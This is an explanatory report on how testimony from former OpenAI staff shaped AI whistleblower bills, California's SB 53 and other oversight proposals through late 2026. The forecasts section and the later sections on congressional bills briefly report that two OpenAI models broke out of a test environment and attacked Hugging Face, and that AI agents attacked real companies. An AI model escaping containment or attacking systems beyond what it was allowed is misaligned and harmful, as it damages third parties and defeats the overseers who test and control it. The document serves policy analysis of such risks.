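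### The forecasts

Saunders forecast that a company might build AGI in as little as three years, and put the odds of a catastrophically dangerous system in roughly the same period at 10% or higher. Counted from the hearing, both periods run until September 2027, so it is too early to judge either forecast.

The second will be hard to judge even then. Hendrix records that Saunders introduced it with the words "when I thought about this", so he may have made the estimate while he still worked at OpenAI, and his three years may end sooner. A forecast of 10% is also compatible with such a system appearing or not, so testing his judgement would take many forecasts. No senator asked what he would count as catastrophically dangerous.

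Readers can partly check Saunders's testimony against OpenAI's own risk levels. He referred to them at the hearing when he said the company was not ready for models that could help novices make biological weapons or carry out unprecedented cyberattacks. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, High for biological risk. It did so as a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

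In September 2026, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber risk (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In the original framework, as Saunders quotes it, that level covered a model able to find and exploit weaknesses in all software, which could let a single actor cause a catastrophe. If OpenAI still defined Critical that way, it would have announced the kind of system he had warned about, a year before his deadline. But the company rewrote the framework in April 2025, so the label may no longer describe the same danger. The classification makes his estimate seem more plausible but doesn't show that it has come true.

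Astra also tests the promise Saunders had argued for. On 1 September, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI can present this as reducing the risk before release, but Saunders's objection still applies if the company alone decides whether the restrictions are good enough.

Another of his undated predictions was that OpenAI ran a real risk of missing important dangerous capabilities in future systems. This has some support. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to AI safety experts, the models may already have reached a level at which the company's own policy required it to pause their development. Brockman later conceded part of the point, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’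 cyber skills*. OpenAI had misjudged the extent of those skills but had not missed them altogether, since it was already treating one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a High cyber risk.

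## How did legislators use what they were told?

Legislators have mostly used insiders' accounts to question AI companies and to support bills they had already planned. The accounts more clearly influenced one new bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025, which Congress has not passed.

The insiders' influence on legislators is easy to overstate. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills on AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), so some were bound to resemble something a witness had asked for. Such a resemblance may be a coincidence. A letter, speech, press release or bill that mentions the insiders or their claims is much better evidence that a legislator used what they said.

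### A framework that came before the witnesses

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework for AI legislation in September 2023, a year before Saunders and Toner testified to their subcommittee. *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review 09/01/2023—09/08/2023* (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2023) notes that the framework followed hearings with industry and academic leaders, including Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Company heads therefore had a chance to influence the framework before the four insiders did.

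It had five parts, which CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Toner works, lists as follows:

- licences for AI companies, issued by an independent oversight body
- legal accountability for harm
- national security and international competition
- transparency
- protection for consumers and children.

People in Washington were already discussing a licensing agency. CSET's executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the government might need a new organisation to license AI software.

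At the 2024 hearing, Blumenthal described the framework and asked the witnesses how to strengthen it. Saunders said that the oversight body and the transparency requirements would be "important steps". When Senator Dick Durbin asked whether the government could regulate AI at all, Harris said that the framework contained the key elements he would recommend. Durbin replied, "I was hoping you would say that." Toner and Mitchell did not endorse the framework by name when they spoke.

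Legislators were clearly using insiders here to support a plan they already had, but there was no bill yet for anyone to endorse. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. A year later, Hendrix records, he told colleagues that he would not hold them to supporting the bill "because the text is important", and that he hoped to have the text "very, very shortly". Harris and Saunders could support the idea of an oversight body without saying which companies would need a licence or when the body could refuse one. The framework had not become law when that Congress ended in January 2025.

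Blumenthal closed the hearing by saying that he wanted to achieve AI's promise with what Toner had called "a light touch", though he added that people would disagree about what that meant. Toner had used the phrase for measures that did not include licences for developers, while Blumenthal kept to his own more demanding plan.

Her argument about the gap in whistleblower laws was more important. Blumenthal, who chaired a Senate subcommittee, publicly accepted it, restating it in his own words and calling it "a very important point". The Right to Warn signers had made the same argument in June.

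### The letters to OpenAI in the summer of 2024

Five senators, Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King, wrote to Altman with questions about the insiders' claims on 22 July 2024, two months before the hearing. According to AIWI, they asked him to confirm that OpenAI would remove any terms it could use to penalise employees who raised concerns. They also asked how the company checked its progress on its safety commitments.

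Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa with a long interest in whistleblowers, sent his own letter on 1 August asking how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities. The whistleblowers who complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission had alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get such permission.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, followed on 8 August with a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2024). They quoted Altman's May 2023 testimony that it was vital for AI companies to test their systems before release. They compared this with the release of GPT-4 in India and with reports of rushed tests on GPT-4o, and asked him to explain the "discrepancy". At the hearing five weeks later, Hawley said senators would that day "start to test those promises"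 that executives had made, then read Altman's words to Toner.

Warren and Trahan relied on newspaper reports and the complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and they made at least one mistake. They wrote that a group of current and former employees had published an open letter the previous month saying they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The Right to Warn letter had come out two months earlier and does not contain those words. Kokotajlo had said almost exactly that to explain his own resignation, and the legislators attributed it to the whole group.

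Their questions were better than their summary of the evidence. Several asked for a number, a document or a plain answer:

- How many reports had OpenAI's anonymous hotline received, how many had reached the board, and had the company punished anyone who used it?
- If the employee handbook and an employee's contract conflicted, which one applied?
- On what occasions had a product bypassed the company's safety procedures?
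- How capable did a model have to be before the Deployment Safety Board had to approve its release?
- Would OpenAI's planned agreement with the US AI Safety Institute allow the institute to delay or stop a release?

The question about the handbook followed up on OpenAI's 31 July answer to the five senators, in which Jason Kwon said that the handbook banned retaliation and allowed staff to report to any government agency. But a company can rewrite its handbook at any time, and an employee whose signed contract seemed to forbid such a report might not want to rely on the handbook.

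The letter also raised a problem that reporters, not the insiders, had brought up. Altman had personal investments worth at least $2.8 billion, some in companies that did business with OpenAI. For example, he had put more than $1 million into a chip start-up, and OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. Warren and Trahan argued that such deals gave him another reason to release products quickly.

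In the three letters, lawmakers put insiders' claims to OpenAI and asked for answers. None of the letters was a subpoena, so OpenAI had no legal duty to reply. Kwon answered the five senators within nine days and confirmed on the record that the company had cancelled the non-disparagement terms for current and former staff.

In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on how staff can raise concerns. The policy confirms that they may report to government agencies, but AIWI warns that its promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding. The senators' letters or the press coverage might have encouraged OpenAI to publish the policy, though the company said it "has long had" it.

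### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Warren and Trahan told Altman that the revelations from his former employees showed that AI needed strong whistleblower protections. On 15 May 2025, Grassley, by then chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to provide them.

There is fairly good evidence that insiders influenced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* reports that Senator Grassley's office had obtained the OpenAI whistleblowers' letter to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *ICYMI Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, his office justified the bill partly by complaining that some AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage current and former staff from making disclosures to the federal government.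 This was also the whistleblowers' central claim, though the office did not name any company there.

It is harder to show that the 2024 hearing made a difference. The Office of Senator Coons (2025) quotes Grassley as saying that too many people who work in AI "feel they're unable to speak up", but he could have learned this from the letter or from the news. The list of original sponsors is suggestive, because five of the six had already dealt with the insiders or their claims. Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar had questioned the witnesses at the hearing, Schatz had signed the July letter, and the other two sponsors were Grassley and Chris Coons, who was the exception. But Blumenthal, who had led the discussion of whistleblowers, was not a sponsor.

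The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a security lapse that could allow someone to acquire a state-of-the-art AI system by theft or other means. The second includes breaking a federal law or failing to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the conduct fell into either category.

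The first definition closely fits Saunders's testimony about OpenAI's access controls. Under this bill, an employee in his position could have reported the weakness before anyone exploited it, and without identifying a law that OpenAI had broken. However, the bill does not mention him, and others had warned about the same danger, including Leopold Aschenbrenner in his memo to OpenAI's board.

Some of the insiders' other complaints would be harder to protect. A worker who saw a company skip a required test on a model that might help make biological weapons would have a good case for protection, but one who thought a safety team needed more computing power would have to explain what specific danger the shortage created. A forecast that AGI might arrive in three years would probably not be enough on its own.

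The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, managers who could deal with the problem, and any member or committee of Congress, so it would have covered what Saunders told the Senate. It does not list journalists or the public among the people an employee may tell. The Right to Warn signers had wanted companies to tolerate public disclosures when other channels failed, but the bill would not require that.

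AIWI's summary overstates the bill by claiming that it would make restrictive nondisclosure agreements "unenforceable". Employees could not sign away the bill's own protections, so a company could not use a contract to punish someone for telling Congress about a dangerous model. The same contract might still apply to someone who told a newspaper. The bill also might not protect Toner, since its definition of covered people includes current and former employees and contractors, and she was a board member who never worked for OpenAI.

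An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not decide within 180 days, the employee could usually take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. Remedies would include getting the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation for legal costs. The company could not force the case into private arbitration.

The bill also borrows its rules of proof from a law that protects whistleblowers in aviation. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the company's decision. The company would then have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. These rules would make it harder for a company to punish a whistleblower and claim a different reason.

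*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections were not a reason. The bill's rules would not establish who is right, but if she could show that her objections contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to produce strong evidence for its explanation.

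The Senate sent the bill to its health and labour committee, and BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, listed no further action on it a year later. Elissa Slotkin had joined as a seventh sponsor. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues say this version improves on the original bill by covering contractors, but the original already covered them.

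In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which requires no vote if no senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft bill in June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years. It appears to be the draft that Sayidali and colleagues call the Great American AI Act, which has its own whistleblower protections. If so, Trahan, one of the first legislators to demand better protection for OpenAI's former staff, has helped write a bill that could give AI workers new federal rights while suspending state safety rules.

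### Outside testing and Hawley's inquiry

Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to test the most advanced AI systems, and developers could not release a system without taking part. A company that broke this rule would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

Saunders had asked the two senators for outside tests before and after release, and their bill would provide a version of them. But the senators had proposed licences and an oversight body before they heard from him, so the bill may simply continue their earlier plan. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, presumably this one. This followed a summer in which AI agents had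 attacked real companies.

Those attacks also led to Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI. Both companies had already disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so he did not need a former employee to tell him about it. Kokotajlo testified at the related hearing three weeks after the inquiry began, so his testimony could help explain the incident but cannot have prompted the inquiry.

Two letters are better examples of an insider leading to an inquiry. Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg the day after Sarah Wynn-Williams testified, and Liam Byrne's letter to the AI companies in London mentioned whistleblowers.

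### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California has gone further than Congress. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener put its whistleblower provisions into a new bill, SB 53, in early 2025. At that stage, it did not include the safety duties that had made SB 1047 controversial.

The expert group that Newsom had appointed after the veto published its report on frontier AI policy in June 2025. The report recommended more transparency, and treated whistleblower protections as one way to achieve it. It also discussed protecting employees who report dangers in good faith, even when a company has not broken the law. Wiener then added safety and disclosure duties to SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September. The report may have made the larger bill easier for Newsom to accept, but the whistleblower provisions cannot have come from it because they were already in the bill.

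SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. Most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company protects unreleased models from theft by insiders as well as outsiders. Before releasing a new model, these developers must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

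The protection for employees is narrower than it was in the bill that Saunders and Kokotajlo supported. The table compares both with Grassley's proposal.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could report | Employees of covered developers | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
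| What they could report | A violation, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A security lapse, a violation of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they could tell | The attorney general or labor commissioner | The attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or certain people in the company |
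| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Pending in the Senate |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the federal bill's standard, which sets no such minimum, is broader and arguably better suited to AI. They point out that courts have applied the federal bill's wording to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe.

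The limit on who can report may matter even more. Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably would not have counted as someone responsible for the risk of safety incidents. Saunders might have, since he worked on ways to supervise and understand AI systems, but his employer could have disputed it. An engineer who finds a serious problem in another team's work would have the same difficulty. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a crime or other violation, but the insiders considered that kind of protection inadequate.

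SB 53 gives some employees a benefit that SB 1047's supporters had wanted. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send anyone who files a report an update at least once a month on what it is doing about the problem. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. No such rule existed in 2024, when Warren and Trahan asked Altman how many hotline reports had reached OpenAI's board.

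AIWI says that the disclosures about OpenAI influenced SB 53 and a proposed Michigan law that also protects whistleblowers. AIWI campaigns for such protections, so it has a reason to stress the insiders' success. Its claim is plausible for California, where Saunders and Kokotajlo had argued for the earlier bill by name and Wiener kept the whistleblower protections that would have helped people like them. It less convincingly explains SB 53's disclosure rules, which many researchers and campaigners had also requested.

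New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to have safety protocols and report serious incidents, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The state's general whistleblower law already protected private employees who reported a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of legal violations. New York's example shows that a legislature could close much of this gap in protection without hearing from AI employees.

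### Would the same laws exist without the insiders?

Incidents explain much of what Congress did in 2026 better than testimony does. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists two new bills from that month. On 21 July Mark Warner introduced one that would create a testing framework for the most advanced models and a voluntary incident-reporting system. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

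Warner introduced his bill on the same day that OpenAI admitted its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Congressional staff rarely write a bill in a day, so Warner must have been working on it already. He had also signed the July 2024 letter about OpenAI's agreements, which shows that he had followed the subject for two years. The attack may have affected how much attention these bills received more than it affected their contents.

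A third bill from July, the Frontier Act, would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). Toner had recommended transparency rules and outside audits to the Senate in 2024. But by 2026, outside testing and incident reporting were standard proposals that a legislator could have taken from SB 53, many policy papers or the companies.

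The whistleblower bill also had powerful support from outside AI. Grassley has worked on whistleblower laws since 1986, and the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project endorsed his bill. Important parts of it already existed in other laws when OpenAI's staff complained. Its central phrase, "substantial and specific danger", comes from the law that protects federal employees, and its complaint procedure comes from the aviation law. The insiders supplied a reason to apply these parts to AI companies and an example that was easy to explain, OpenAI's exit agreements.

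Lobbying may explain why so little of this has become law. Harris told the Senate that it had weakened bills in California. SB 53 is easier on companies than SB 1047 was. It omits two of the earlier bill's strictest requirements, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Anthropic, which had only cautiously supported SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

Companies were not to blame for every failure. Newsom gave reasons of his own for the veto, and Congress often fails to pass popular bills even when AI companies' lobbying is not involved. At the 2024 hearing, Blumenthal hoped AI legislation could match the Senate's 91–3 vote for the Kids Online Safety Act, but the House did not pass that bill before that Congress ended. Klobuchar also complained at the hearing that the Senate's Republican leader was holding up her two bills on election deepfakes, though both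 had cleared a committee.

The insiders deserve most credit for the whistleblower provisions. They described a problem that few outsiders could have known about, since the agreements were secret. At least two of the legislators who took it up cited the insiders' claims in writing. The insiders deserve much less credit for the proposals on testing and oversight, which had other supporters before 2024 and gained new ones after the attacks of 2026.

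### What the insiders asked for and what they got

Any bill that Congress does not pass before 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections, and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Grassley and Hawley will lose their committee chairs, but their whistleblower bill has enough Democratic sponsors to survive the change of majority. In November, Congress had not yet finished the defence bill, which could still carry Grassley's amendment.

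In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks, and a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The table shows where five of the insiders' main requests stood at the start of December 2026.

| Request | Law | Pending | Dropped |
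|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for reports of dangers that break no law | California, for some safety staff and catastrophic risks; New York, under its general whistleblower law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act; the defence bill amendment | SB 1047's wider protection |
| A government contact point | California's attorney general can receive reports, but has no special office for them | Grassley's bill lists officials whom staff may tell, but creates no new office | None |
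| Outside testing before and after release | None; some companies have voluntary agreements with the government | Risk Evaluation Act; Frontier Act; Warner's bill | SB 1047's annual audits |
| Published results | California, as summaries that the developers write | Frontier Act | None |
| An oversight body | New York, from 2027 | Risk Evaluation Act, as a testing programme in an existing department | The licensing body in the 2023 framework; SB 1047's state board |

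The contact point has made the least progress, although it would probably cost less than anything else on the list and take no power away from the companies. Saunders had asked for officials who would understand a technical complaint and could act on it. Under Grassley's bill, an employee could safely tell any member of Congress about a flaw in a model's safeguards, but would still have to guess which members had staff who could judge whether the flaw was serious.
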